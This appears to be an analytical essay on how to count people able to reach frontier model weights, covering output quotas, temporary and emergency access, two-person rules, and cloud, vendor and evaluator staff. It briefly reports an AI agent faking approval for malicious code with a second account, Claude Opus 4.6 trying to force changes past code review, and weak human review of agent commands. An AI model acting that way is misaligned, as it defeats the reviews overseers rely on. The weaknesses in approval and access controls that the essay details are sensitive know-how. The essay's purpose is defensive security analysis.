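Limits on data leaving the server hinder some kinds of research more than others. A chart or a page of test results fits easily within 400 kilobytes, but a model's internal signals don't. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each passes on 10,000 numbers, at two bytes each, for every token it processes. Saving all of them takes 2 megabytes per token. A monthly quota of 1 GB would cover 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words, and at 400 kilobytes an hour, exporting the data for a single token would take five hours. Researchers can avoid most of this transfer by doing the analysis on the secure server and exporting only the results, but that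 works less well when they don't yet know what they are looking for.

Compressing legitimate output allows a tighter output limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed text written by language models to about a tenth of its size without losing any information. When a model rewrote its answers more concisely before compression, they shrank to 3 or 4 percent of their original size. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so compression should help the defender more than the thief.

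In their most extreme design, a strong model sends out only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model's questions. With ten answers, the weaker model solved 7 to 38 percent of the harder test problems that only stronger models had solved. Much of the gain came from the weaker model rechecking its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, it solved 7.9 percent of these problems with the strong model's answers and 6.5 percent when it answered its own questions. This design might suit some customers, but it is of little use to researchers studying what happens inside the strong model.

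Isolated networks are even harder to work with. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, but it has not published the result. It had put little effort into the matching physical security. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon.

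Isolating a finished model is easier than isolating one that researchers run their own code on. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends a design with fixed software and limited connectivity for uses such as national security and emergency response, but researchers can't do much with fixed software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) argues that security standards for frontier AI data centers need to be "productivity-optimised" for each use. Otherwise, developers may grant exceptions to the people who find the limits most painful, who are often those who work most closely with the weights.

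### Whether to count these researchers

When nothing limits what researchers' code can output, the case for counting them is very strong. They can copy the weights alone with their everyday tools, and so can anyone who steals their login. Greenblatt also read Anthropic's footnote as including them.

Researchers whose output is limited are harder to classify. One reason to count them is that the limit depends on guesses about how far the weights can be compressed, which have looked less safe since 2024. Limits also fail or gain exceptions, and the public seldom hears about it.

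The main argument against counting these researchers is that it would make the number less informative. Someone who would need 29 years to send out a quarter of a four-bit copy is a much smaller risk than someone who could take the whole model over a weekend. If a developer with 300 researchers has to report 300 both before and after it installs a strict output limit, the count neither reflects the improvement nor gives the developer a reason to make it. Karnofsky's point that authorized people may be unable to carry off a copy applies here too.

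The second argument is better if the developer publishes enough for others to check it. The developer could give one figure for researchers with unlimited output and another for those under a limit, along with each researcher's quota, the limit on total output, and the size of the smallest copy it considers useful. A thief with access to the system could probably learn the limit anyway, so publishing it should reveal little. If a developer won't publish the limit, outsiders should count both groups.

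## Permanent, temporary and emergency access

Most of the people in the examples so far have standing access, meaning they hold their permissions all the time. Many companies instead grant sensitive permissions for a few hours on request, which is called just-in-time access. A company that switches to just-in-time access can announce that nobody has standing access to its weights, even if the same employees can still reach them whenever they like.

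### How just-in-time access works

Microsoft sells a typical system, Privileged Identity Management, which controls administrator roles in its Azure cloud and other products. It works like this:

1. An administrator makes an employee eligible for a role, either permanently or between set dates. The employee can't use the role yet.
2. When the employee needs the role, they ask to activate it, choose how long they want it for and give a reason.
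3. If the company requires approval, the system emails the approvers, who accept or refuse the request.
4. The employee can use the role until the time runs out, and then has to activate it again.
5. The system keeps a history of requests and approvals for auditors.

Microsoft says there is "no difference in the access given" to eligible and permanent holders of a role. Eligible holders don't need that access all the time.

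Google offers a similar service and says its logs show who had access, when, why and who approved it. An auditor should work from logs like these and be careful with lists of permissions. On Google's cloud, a permission with an end date stays in the list after it expires until somebody deletes it, so counting the names would overstate how many people have access.

### Four counts

Once access can be temporary, a company can count it in at least four ways:

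- The standing count is the number of people who have access on a given date without asking.
- The eligible count is the number of other people who could request access on that date.
- The active count is the number of different people who activated their access at least once during a period.
- Person-hours are the total length of all the activations in that period.

Suppose nobody at a company has standing access, but 120 employees are eligible to activate temporary access. During one quarter, 35 of them activate it a total of 210 times, for four hours each time.

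| Count | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, on the last day of the quarter | 0 | Who can reach the weights right now without asking? |
| Eligible, on the same day | 120 | Whom might a spy recruit, and whose logins are worth stealing? |
| Active, during the quarter | 35 | Who used their access, and so could have taken a copy? |
| Person-hours, during the quarter | 840 | For how long was somebody's access switched on? |

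A quarter of 91 days has 2,184 hours, so on average about 0.4 people had access at any moment. If all 120 had kept standing access, the total would have been 262,080 person-hours. Just-in-time access cut that total by 99.7 percent, but a foreign intelligence service could still target any of the 120 people. At its third security level, RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights. The company should screen all 120, since any of them could activate their access tomorrow.

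The active count depends on the length of the period. If 35 people are active in every quarter and the list of eligible employees never changes, the annual count could be from 35 to 120. The company can also use the active count to shorten the list. Of the 120 eligible employees, 85 didn't use their access during the quarter. Some may be emergency backups, but the company could probably remove many of the others without affecting anyone's work.

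### When temporary access lowers the risk

Just-in-time access helps most against stolen logins. A thief who logs in as an eligible employee has to request access before copying the weights, whereas standing access would let the thief start at once. The request creates a record and may alert the employee or an approver.

The time limit also helps, but four hours at one gigabit per second is long enough to copy the four-bit version of Kimi K3, and a thief could take the full-size version in four sessions. A short grant therefore works much better when combined with an output limit. Expiry also has no effect on copies already made.

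Requiring approval helps prevent theft only if the approver would refuse a request from someone who planned to steal the weights. An on-call engineer has a good reason to ask for access most weeks, so even a careful approver will nearly always agree. Such an engineer can still take the weights without an accomplice and belongs in the count of people who can act alone.

### When it only renames the group

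A company can also set up just-in-time access so that it changes very little. In Microsoft's system, approval is optional, and if the company doesn't require it, an eligible employee can start using the role immediately. The company can require a support ticket number, but Microsoft notes that the system doesn't check whether the number matches a real ticket. The system may also skip the second login check if the employee passed one earlier in the session.

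Google's customers can let a software account or an AI agent approve requests by checking the ticket automatically. This is faster than human approval, and it blocks requests that have no ticket. But if an eligible employee can write a ticket that passes the check, all 120 employees in the example can get the weights without another person's approval, while the number with standing access remains zero.

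Long or repeated grants have a similar effect. Microsoft lets a company set the maximum length of an activation from one to 24 hours. Suppose the 35 active employees each activate their access for eight hours every working day. Over a quarter with 65 working days, that comes to 18,200 person-hours instead of 840. The other three counts are still 0, 120 and 35, although these employees now have access whenever they are at work. A developer that publishes only those three would look the same in both cases.

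Google also describes a method in which employees borrow the permissions of a software account. A company can require them to go through a service that requires a reason each time. If it instead gives an employee the right to borrow the account directly, the employee can do so at any time, so an access count should treat this as standing access. Google lists it under temporary access because each login credential is short-lived, which does make accidents less likely.

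### Testing "no one has standing access"

RAND's third security level includes the rule that "no one has persistent access." RAND gives two brief examples: employees must renew their permissions periodically, and they view code through a web page instead of keeping a copy on their own machine, where it would presumably outlast the permission.

RAND doesn't say how often employees should renew their access. A company where everybody renews twice a year seems to satisfy the wording, even though its employees can use their access at any time for six months without asking. In practice, they have standing access. Other rules at the same level are stricter. For example, security staff must review sensitive actions before anyone carries them out, which RAND accepts may cause significant delays.

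It is also unclear how the rule fits with RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20 people for different kinds of access. If the caps apply only to people whose access is switched on at a given moment, a company could rotate hundreds of employees through the 20 places for people who can copy the weights. Applying the caps to everyone eligible for access makes more sense. Anthropic took a similar approach in its 2025 footnote, counting people who could request temporary access as sophisticated insiders.

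An auditor who is told that nobody has standing access should therefore ask for the eligible count and the person-hours, and find out whether a human approves each request. The auditor should also ask who can edit the list of eligible employees, because anyone who can add themselves to it has the same kind of power as Noor, who could rewrite the rules for both the file and the key. The claim that nobody has standing access may also leave out emergency accounts.

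### Break-glass access

Just-in-time access depends on the systems that check and approve requests. When these fail, the engineers who could repair them may be unable to log in. Microsoft's examples include a phone network outage that stops everyone from completing the second login step, and the departure of the last person with full administrator rights. A company can also lock itself out if all its top administrators are only eligible for their rights, activating those rights needs approval, and it has named no approvers. Break-glass access lets people bypass the normal steps in such emergencies.

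Microsoft recommends keeping its highest administrator role permanently active on at least two emergency accounts and exempting them from policies that might block a login. By default, these accounts belong to no particular employee. The login devices are kept in fireproof safes in separate places accessible to several administrators.

Most of the safeguards take effect after somebody has used the account. Every login should set off an alert, and a team should then review whether the use was justified. An alert may come too late if a thief needs only three hours to copy the weights. Microsoft also advises companies to test the accounts and update the list of authorized people at least every 90 days, and to change the safe combinations when someone who knows them leaves.

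The company's count of zero people with standing access can be wrong if it has emergency accounts. Suppose two such accounts can reach the weights, and nine administrators can open the safe holding the credentials without asking anyone. All nine then have standing access. If four of them are also on the list of 120, 125 people have one or both kinds of access. Counting the accounts would give two, and counting permissions under employees' own names would give zero.

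Google's service allows a milder version, in which selected emergency responders activate their access without waiting for approval. Although they can act alone, they belong in the eligible count because they use their own names and their access still expires.

Experts interviewed by RAND said that even where a company has several layers of access control and encryption, certain people may have break-glass access to sensitive information, such as all the relevant encryption keys. These people might work in operations, the legal department or even law enforcement, and have this access for administrative or compliance reasons as well as for emergencies. RAND is particularly concerned about this route because it bypasses many of the defenses, and because some of these departments know little about technology and are easier to attack. RAND doesn't say how common such access is, or whether it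 exists at any AI developer.

A lawyer with all the keys would still need the encrypted file. If she can't reach it, she is in the same position as Marco, who could use the key but not read the file, and she counts only if the definition allows an accomplice. An auditor who looks only at technical staff could easily miss her.

RAND's fifth level, which rules out key recovery, also forbids breaking a security policy to restore a failed system. Few companies with paying customers would accept that rule today, so most will probably have some emergency access to count.

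### Security clearances as a precedent

The US government has had to make the same distinction for classified information. In its first official count, for 2010, it reported 4.2 million security clearances. According to Security Magazine's *Security-Cleared Population Passes 4.8 Million* (2012), that figure covered only clearances people were using to get information. A total of 4.7 million people were eligible for access.

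Later reports give both figures. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI)'s *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) divides cleared people into two groups. Those "in access" have passed an investigation and been briefed into access to classified information. Those "not in access" were also investigated and cleared, because their jobs are sensitive and they might need access immediately, but they don't get access until they need it. ODNI's *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* also includes in the second group people who no longer need classified information but still hold sensitive positions.

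ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) describes the 2019 report as the last one released, and no later edition appears to be public. These are its figures for October 1, 2019:

| Level | In access | Eligible, not in access | Total eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 1,251,958 | 132,102 | 1,384,060 |
| Secret or Confidential | 1,697,798 | 1,162,079 | 2,859,877 |
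| All | 2,949,756 | 1,294,181 | 4,243,937 |

About 30 percent of the eligible people had no access. The share was 10 percent at the Top Secret level and 41 percent at the lower levels, so the overall figure describes neither group well. A developer with several secret models would likewise do better to report a separate figure for each.

News reports tend to use the larger total. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* pointed out that the total of 4.9 million included people who had never received access. Two years later the total fell by more than 635,000, or 12.3 percent, but the number of people with access fell by only 164,000, as Aftergood (2015) reported in *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year*. A developer could report a similarly large drop by removing employees who never use their access from its eligible list.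 Removing them would still be worthwhile, because each of them is a possible target.

The comparison with weights isn't exact. Being in access is close to standing access, but someone who is only eligible for classified information can't activate access with a few clicks. ODNI also publishes no equivalent of an active count or person-hours, so its reports don show how many people read a secret document in a given year. It reports 964,138 clearance approvals in fiscal 2019, but some of its databases don't distinguish first approvals from renewals. If a developer reported 210 grants of access to its weights, readers similarly wouldn't know how many people were involved.

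Even the basic headcounts may be wrong. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, examined data from seven agencies for the third quarter of fiscal 2024. Of 28 statistics on the number of cleared people, 14 were inaccurate, nine of them by at least 50 percent, and another 10 were incomplete. ODNI's form has two fields for the same headcount, and five of the seven agencies entered different numbers in them.

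GAO found many of the errors in its wider review by recalculating agencies' totals from their individual case records. An auditor could do the same with a developer's access logs. This would catch a wrong total but not an administrator who used a route the logs don't cover.

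## Two-person rules

Under a two-person rule, also known as multi-party authorization, software blocks access to the weights until one person has requested it and another has approved it. If the rule works, nobody can take the weights alone, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who could take part in a theft. If 40 people could take part, the company can truthfully report a count of zero, for people who can take the weights alone, or 40, for people who could take them with a colleague's help.

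### How software enforces the rule

A two-person rule follows the same steps as just-in-time access, except that a colleague must approve the request. The software rejects any approval from the requester's own account and records both names.

Code changes go through a similar process, in which the request is the proposed change. If the author edits the change after approval, the software should require a new approval. Otherwise the approver may have agreed to something quite different from what runs.

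Under a two-person rule, the approver usually agrees to the access but doesn't watch what happens next, so on-call engineers can still count as able to act alone. The rule works better when the approver can see the whole action in advance, such as a few lines of code or a copy going to a named data center.

### Splitting a key between several people

A company can also build the requirement into a key, so that at least k of its n holders must act together to use it. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. When k is 2, the method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

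Suppose the secret is 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and does all its arithmetic with remainders after dividing by 11. Holder number x receives the remainder of 7 + 3x, so the first three holders get 10, 2 and 5. Any two of them can work out the line and find its value at x = 0, which is 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because every possible secret fits that holder's share with some slope. For larger k, the company replaces the line with a random curve:

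f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here, s is the secret, the a's are random numbers, and p is a prime number larger than both s and n. "Mod p" means taking the remainder after dividing by p. Holder number x gets f(x), and any k holders can recover s.

The main advantage of splitting the key over using a software rule is that no administrator can lower the number of shares required by changing a setting. But if the holders combine their shares on one machine, whoever controls that machine can keep the key and use it alone. Some newer schemes avoid this by having each holder's device do part of the decryption, so nobody assembles the key. As with any key kept in a safe, the count should include people who can reach the shares as well as the holders. If two shares are enough, a facilities manager who can open two of the safes can get the key.

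Key-splitting suits rare events, such as recovering a master key after a disaster. It works poorly for a serving fleet, because machines restart at all hours and can't wait for several people to arrive.

### Forty people, 780 pairs

Suppose 40 engineers may request access to the weights, and any of them may approve any other's request. If approvers refuse improper requests, nobody can act alone, and the access count with no accomplices is 0. With one accomplice allowed, it is 40. The number of possible pairs is

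40 × 39 / 2 = 780

which is a count of possible conspiracies and not of people.

The company should report both the size of the smallest group that can get the weights and the size of the pool that group comes from, in this case "any 2 of 40". If it reports only that zero people can get the weights alone, readers won't know that there are 40 possible targets. Reporting only the 40 would make the company look no safer than one where each of the 40 can act alone.

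A two-person rule gives more protection when the pool of people with access is smaller. As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 40 engineers independently has a 1 in 200 chance of being willing to steal the weights. The chance that at least one is willing is about 18 percent, but the chance that at least two are is only 1.7 percent. With a pool of ten, the chance of at least two falls to about 0.1 percent. The rule's real benefit could be larger, because two willing thieves would still have to find each other, or smaller, because a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one engineer can ask for an introduction to another.

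The details of the rule also change the numbers:

| Arrangement | Smallest group | People who could belong to one | Possible groups of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 engineers approve one another | 2 | 40 | 780 |
| The same, with two approvals per request | 3 | 40 | 9,880 |
| 40 engineers make requests, 5 managers approve them | 2 | 45 | 200 |
| 40 engineers approve one another, 3 administrators can edit the rule | 1 | 3 | 3 |

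Using separate approvers raises the headcount from 40 to 45 but cuts the number of pairs who can access the weights by almost three-quarters, since two engineers can no longer get access without a manager. It also makes the five managers very attractive targets. A company with separate approvers should therefore give the size of each group.

### When one person is enough after all

Any one of the three administrators in the last row can remove the approval requirement, so the smallest group is one, however careful the 40 engineers are. If the company requires a second administrator to approve any change to the rule, the smallest group goes back to two, and the pool is 43 people with 783 possible pairs. Holders of break-glass accounts can also act alone if those accounts skip the approval step.

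A more ordinary problem is that people approve requests without really looking at them. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives some evidence from a related setting. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, usually asks an employee before running a command that the employee hasn't already allowed. According to the report, this review seems weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because reviewers rarely find anything malicious and become less careful. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

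Those employees were checking an AI agent's work, and they may be more careful when a colleague asks for the weights. But almost all the requests that approvers see are also honest, and refusing a colleague is more awkward than refusing a program.

Letting requesters choose their approver makes careless approval more dangerous. Suppose each of an engineer's 39 colleagues has an independent 5 percent chance of approving a bad request. If the software picks one colleague at random, an engineer trying to steal the weights has a 5 percent chance of getting approval, but if the engineer can keep asking until somebody agrees, the chance rises to 86 percent. A refusal should therefore block further requests and alert the security team.

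Even an attentive approver may not suspect a colleague. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking information from their employers. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behavior, or a change in behavior, before the arrest. This supports training staff to report such behavior, but it also suggests that an approver would have had no warning in most cases.

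One attacker may also control two accounts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents with internet access and some of their normal safeguards turned off. According to rud.is, one agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval for the change.

The same trick would be harder inside a developer, because a company issues accounts to its own staff, whereas outsiders can open accounts on many public projects. But software that enforces a two-person rule only checks that two accounts have agreed, which doesn't guarantee that two people have. In the eight-node example, Chloe could reset Ana's password, so a rule requiring approval from both women wouldn't stop Chloe. Anyone who can reset logins, register new security keys or add people to the list of approvers may be able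 to give both approvals.

### RAND's requirements

RAND's third security level requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, whether through a "force submit" feature, direct access to the files or an existing flaw in the system. The concern isn't just theoretical, since Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had, very rarely, tried to force changes into the main copy of a codebase. Anthropic didn't say in the report whether any attempt succeeded.

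RAND doesn't say whether the author of a change can be one of the two approvers. Adding malicious code would take at least two people if the author can be an approver, and three otherwise. Two companies could therefore both claim to meet the requirement but have different levels of protection.

Copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data center, needs approval each time from several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the company must monitor and record the copying. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies. If any three of those 20 could authorize a copy, 1,140 different groups could do so. If the company instead required two of the 20 plus one particular executive, 190 groups could, and a thief would always have to deceive, recruit or impersonate that executive.

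The fourth level adds a delay for changes to the code through which people reach the weights. RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours after a change is proposed before approving and submitting it, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices can't propose and approve a change overnight. The delay helps only if someone looks at the change in that time. A change proposed on a Friday evening could go through on Saturday evening, before anyone is back at work, so it would be safer to count only working hours.

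RAND also applies the idea to physical access. At the fourth level, even two people together can't enter the area that holds the weights without further approval or validation. At the fifth, nobody may interact with the system without other trusted, authorized staff.

### Who qualifies as the second person

The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons sets a much higher standard for the second person than most office software does. At least two authorized people must be present the whole time, and each must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step. The military also screens people for these jobs through its Personnel Reliability Program. At its fourth security level, RAND recommends a comparable program for everyone with direct access to weights, including some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

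An approver who clicks "accept" on a phone between meetings might pass the screening but would fail the rest of the test. Watching a colleague for a whole shift takes a lot of staff time, but a developer could at least require approvers to understand the work. Suppose only 12 of the 40 engineers know the system well enough to tell whether a request makes sense, and the company lets only those 12 approve. The other 28 can still make requests, so the pool remains 40. But the number of possible pairs falls from 780 to 402, and an honest approver is more likely to spot a false reason for a request.

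### What Anthropic has described

Anthropic gave its fullest public description of its two-person rule in May 2025. Any employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. The company calls this peer review and says it makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights. This is a weaker claim than saying no employee could take the weights alone.

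By February 2026, Anthropic's two-person rule also covered "other sensitive resources", which Anthropic didn't name. Its later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview repeats the description, again with a redaction, but the stated reason for the redaction changed from public safety to protecting intellectual property. According to rud.is, the August 2026 Risk Report still lists the rule among ten main security controls. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six, so the rule may have limits that the public can't see.

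The company's rules for code are less specific. In 2025, Anthropic required additional reviews for "some changes" in the codebases that hold weights and security infrastructure, and it used Claude to help with routine reviews. In 2026, Anthropic said that humans review the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure before it enters shared codebases, but only some research code. Neither document specifies how many people must approve a change, so outsiders can't compare the practice with RAND's minimum of two.

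None of these published descriptions specifies how many employees may request access to the weights, how many may approve it, or whether the requester chooses the approver. They also omit what an approver has to know about the work, how often approvers refuse, and who can change the rule. It is unclear whether "access to model weights" includes submitting a research job that loads them or having root on a serving machine. If it doesn't, many people may be able to reach the weights without a second person's approval.

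## Staff of cloud providers, data centers, hardware vendors and other outside firms

Many frontier models run at least partly on machines that the developer doesn't own. The engineers who maintain a rented machine and the technicians who can open its case work for other companies, so a count based on the developer's payroll can miss several ways to reach the weights. The developer's approval software has no record of these workers, and a two-person rule restrains only people who have to ask the developer for access.

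### What each group can reach

| Outside role | What it can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor and firmware engineers at a cloud provider | Software that runs beneath every customer's virtual machines | Code review, signed updates, no login on the host |
| Key-service operators | The service that decrypts customers' data keys | Hardware that never releases a master key, approval by several people |
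| Data-center technicians | Machines, drives and cables, by hand | Locked racks, cameras, encrypted drives, no login |
| Chip vendors' engineers | Faulty accelerators, diagnostic tools, chip firmware | Supervised visits, emptying a machine before repair, signed firmware |
| Contractors | Whatever their accounts at the developer allow | The same controls as for employees |
| Outside evaluators | Usually the model's answers, sometimes internal tools | Limited accounts, company laptops, contracts |

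Hypervisor and firmware engineers are like the people at an AI developer who approve software images. They may never log in to a machine that holds the weights, but the software they write has more control over that machine than its administrator does. A malicious change would normally have to get past several colleagues, so most of these engineers should be counted only if the count includes people who would need accomplices.

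The same goes for people who run a service that manages encryption keys. Even if none of them can extract a master key, someone maintains the software that controls whose decryption requests are granted.

Technicians ordinarily have the weakest route to the weights. If the encryption works, a drive they pull from a rack contains only ciphertext. An accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a chip sent back to the factory holds no weights. A technician is also unlikely to know which of several thousand machines is running a particular model. The danger comes from machines that are still switched on. The cheap memory device that defeated Intel's and AMD's protections in 2025 had to be installed by hand, which is work technicians already do.

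Chip vendors' engineers mostly see machines that the operator has taken out of service. But some faults appear only under full load, and diagnosing them may require giving engineers tools that work while a model is running. The vendor also signs the firmware for every chip it sells. Confidential computing depends on those signatures, so the few people who control the signing process could affect the security of every developer that uses the chip.

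Contractors are the easiest outsiders to count because they have accounts on the developer's own systems, but a payroll list will omit them. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who later objected to Anthropic's definition of an insider, once worked at Anthropic as a contractor to get employee-level access to its models for a research project.

### What AWS says about Nitro

The main evidence that cloud staff can't reach customers' data concerns Nitro, the design of Amazon's current cloud servers. Engineers fix problems on an older type of server by logging in to the host as root, but AWS removed that login from Nitro. Separate cards in a Nitro server handle storage and networking, a security chip protects the firmware, and a minimal hypervisor does little except divide up the processor and memory. Staff manage the server by sending it commands from a fixed list, such as starting or stopping a virtual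 machine. AWS says none of these commands lets any employee, however senior, read a customer's data.

AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the design in late 2022, and NCC Group published its report the next year. AWS had made a set of specific claims:

- Employees can't log in to the host, and no administrative command can read customers' content there.
- Employees can't read customers' encrypted storage or encrypted network traffic.
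- Administrative commands always require a login and permission, and always leave a record.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

NCC Group found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". This is useful evidence because an outside firm put its name to the finding and the claims are specific enough to be proved wrong. But NCC Group reviewed the architecture to assess whether the design supports the claims, which is different from having a team of hardware specialists spend a month attacking a running server.

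The claims cover hosts, storage, networks and administrative commands. None mentions accelerator memory, and the review is older than the accelerator machines that now serve frontier models. In 2024 AWS said that Nitro also isolates customers' AI data from AWS operators on machines with accelerators. It also announced encrypted connections to its own Trainium2 chips and to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The public evidence for this isolation therefore comes mainly from AWS itself.

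Nitro protects a customer from the people who run the servers, but not from the customer's own administrators, so it matters who the customer is. If Anthropic rents servers and runs Claude on them, Anthropic is the customer. Many businesses instead buy Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's own AI service. AWS's documentation for Bedrock has described putting a copy of each supplier's model in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, and that the supplier can't enter. Here the customer that Nitro protects is another team at Amazon. AWS has since described Mantle, a newer system for running models on Bedrock that it also designed to give operators no access. NCC Group's 2022 review could not have covered Mantle.

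### The case that physical access defeats it

One critic of Habryka's argument about cloud providers cited Nitro and said that any competently run cloud offers similar protection.

Habryka answered that attackers have a very long record of breaking into hardware when they have unrestricted physical access to it, and that ordinary data-center machines could not yet resist such attacks. He also cited the 2025 paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which sets out what a provider would need before a developer could safely use it without trusting it. Habryka took this as an admission that providers did not yet meet those requirements.

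Another critic agreed that clouds don't usually offer that kind of protection, but said that providers use guards, vetting, cameras and procedures to make up for what the hardware lacks, and that Habryka had not shown these to be inadequate. The critic added that some of the same companies run clouds for the US government's top-secret data. Habryka replied that, as far as he knew, Claude also ran in the normal data centers, which have weaker protection. The critic also conceded a point that helps Habryka's case, that the big providers employ former state hackers who know how to attack well-defended networks.

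I think much of this disagreement comes from picturing different thieves.

The defenders have in mind an employee working alone at a keyboard with the tools of the job. Habryka has in mind a senior executive who can send a team to a machine and keep supervisors away while the team works. A technician can open the rack but probably can't read the memory. A hardware specialist might be able to read it but can't get into the building, and a manager can let both of them in but has neither skill. All three count as having access if the definition allows each of them two accomplices, but none do if it assumes they act alone.

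An executive may not need willing accomplices, because staff might carry out what looks like a legitimate order to test a machine. Snyder's definition of theft similarly included cases where a thief tricks people into helping. A definition of access that treats deceived helpers as tools would count the executive as able to act alone.

The Nitro evidence is good enough to leave most, but not all, of Amazon's staff out of a count of people who can act alone.

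### Google and Microsoft

A Google paper describes the "physical-to-logical space", the gap between being within arm's reach of a machine and having access to the software running on it. Google tries to keep the first from leading to the second by removing ways to connect to the hardware, giving technicians access only for an assigned task, and having machines respond to signs of tampering. Its Access Transparency service gives customers a log of what Google employees working remotely do with customers' content, and a companion service lets customers approve such access in advance.

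Microsoft's Customer Lockbox also lets customers approve or reject a support engineer's request to access their data to solve a problem. Microsoft says customers get no request in an emergency that falls outside normal procedures, or when an engineer comes across data by accident while repairing the platform.

Promises to log staff access or require approval for it imply that some staff can read the data, whereas AWS says its staff have no mechanism for doing so on Nitro. An auditor should therefore treat engineers covered by a service like Lockbox as eligible for access, as with a developer's own employees under a just-in-time system.

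Google is unusual because it designs the TPU accelerators that Anthropic rents from it and also competes with Anthropic. A Google employee could therefore count as staff of a cloud provider, a chip vendor and a rival developer at once.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. People with access to the department's sensitive data had to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances. The arrangement shows how much formal access can differ from practical access.

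An engineer in China would file a request describing the work, and an escort would accept it, join the engineer on a call and enter the engineer's commands into the government system. ProPublica found that many escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and one escort told its reporters that they couldn't really tell whether the commands were harmless. Some escorts were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned not much more than the minimum wage.

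Microsoft said that its workers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems. That could be true, since escorts typed the engineers' commands for them. But if an escort enters commands without understanding them, a permission graph would show an arrow from the engineer to the escort's account. A count of logins would have included the escorts and left out the engineers, who had most of the practical control.

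ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data. Microsoft said it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests, and within days of the story it announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud.

The case involved government data, not model weights, but it shows the risk of relying on a supplier's description of its staff. Some of the escorts worked for a subcontractor, so Microsoft's payroll would not have listed everyone with a login.

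### What RAND expects of suppliers

RAND raises little concern about clouds at its lower security levels, and notes that organizations gain various protections simply by using a modern provider. At the second level it asks developers to review their suppliers' security, and at the third it asks that security along the supply chain match the developer's own. The third-level measures still include a secure cloud network for developers that use one.

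RAND lists "preventing third-party access" among the personnel measures for its fourth security level. Read strictly, that would rule out any supplier whose staff could get at the weights. The level would also be hard for an ordinary cloud service to meet because RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware there at the points that matter most for security. It says developers may have to change how data centers are set up.

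RAND also warns that an investor or partner can use its influence over a developer to obtain access that looks legitimate, for example by promoting a joint project that uses the partner's software. No server design can remove this threat, so RAND's fourth security level includes vetting investors. RAND cites the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used normal business with American companies to steal trade secrets. Amazon and Google both host Claude and own stakes in Anthropic, which puts them in the category RAND describes, though it is not evidence of bad intent.

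### METR's employee-like access

The group of outside evaluators grew in the autumn of 2026. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September to giving evaluators employee-like access to how they train, test and deploy models. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, had begun to receive this access.

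The phrase "employee-like" reveals very little about access to weights, because some employees of an AI company have root on serving machines and others have only a chat window. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, desks and the use of internal tools and systems, at roughly the level of its own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models.

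Weights are on neither list. Anthropic excludes architecture, which suggests that it doesn't mean the six to read the weights, since someone with the weights could probably work out much of the architecture. Its explanation supports the same conclusion. Anthropic says that evaluators also work with other companies, and that details of the architecture seldom help to assess risk but could do a lot of damage if they leaked. It will share those details when they are relevant, with explicit internal approval.

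That argument concerns what Anthropic has authorized, but whether the six have effective access depends on what the tools can do. If the risk assessment team can submit research jobs that load the weights, and nothing limits the output, METR's staff could copy them, regardless of how little they are supposed to know about the architecture. They couldn't if the team can only send questions to models and read internal documents and logs. A careful auditor would list the six as unresolved until Anthropic says which kind of access the team has.

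Anthropic has taken steps to contain the risk. The six work under an enforceable contract, and other METR employees are kept separate from their work. Because the six use Anthropic's hardware, a break-in at METR wouldn't automatically give attackers a path into Anthropic. This precaution is sensible because attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses.

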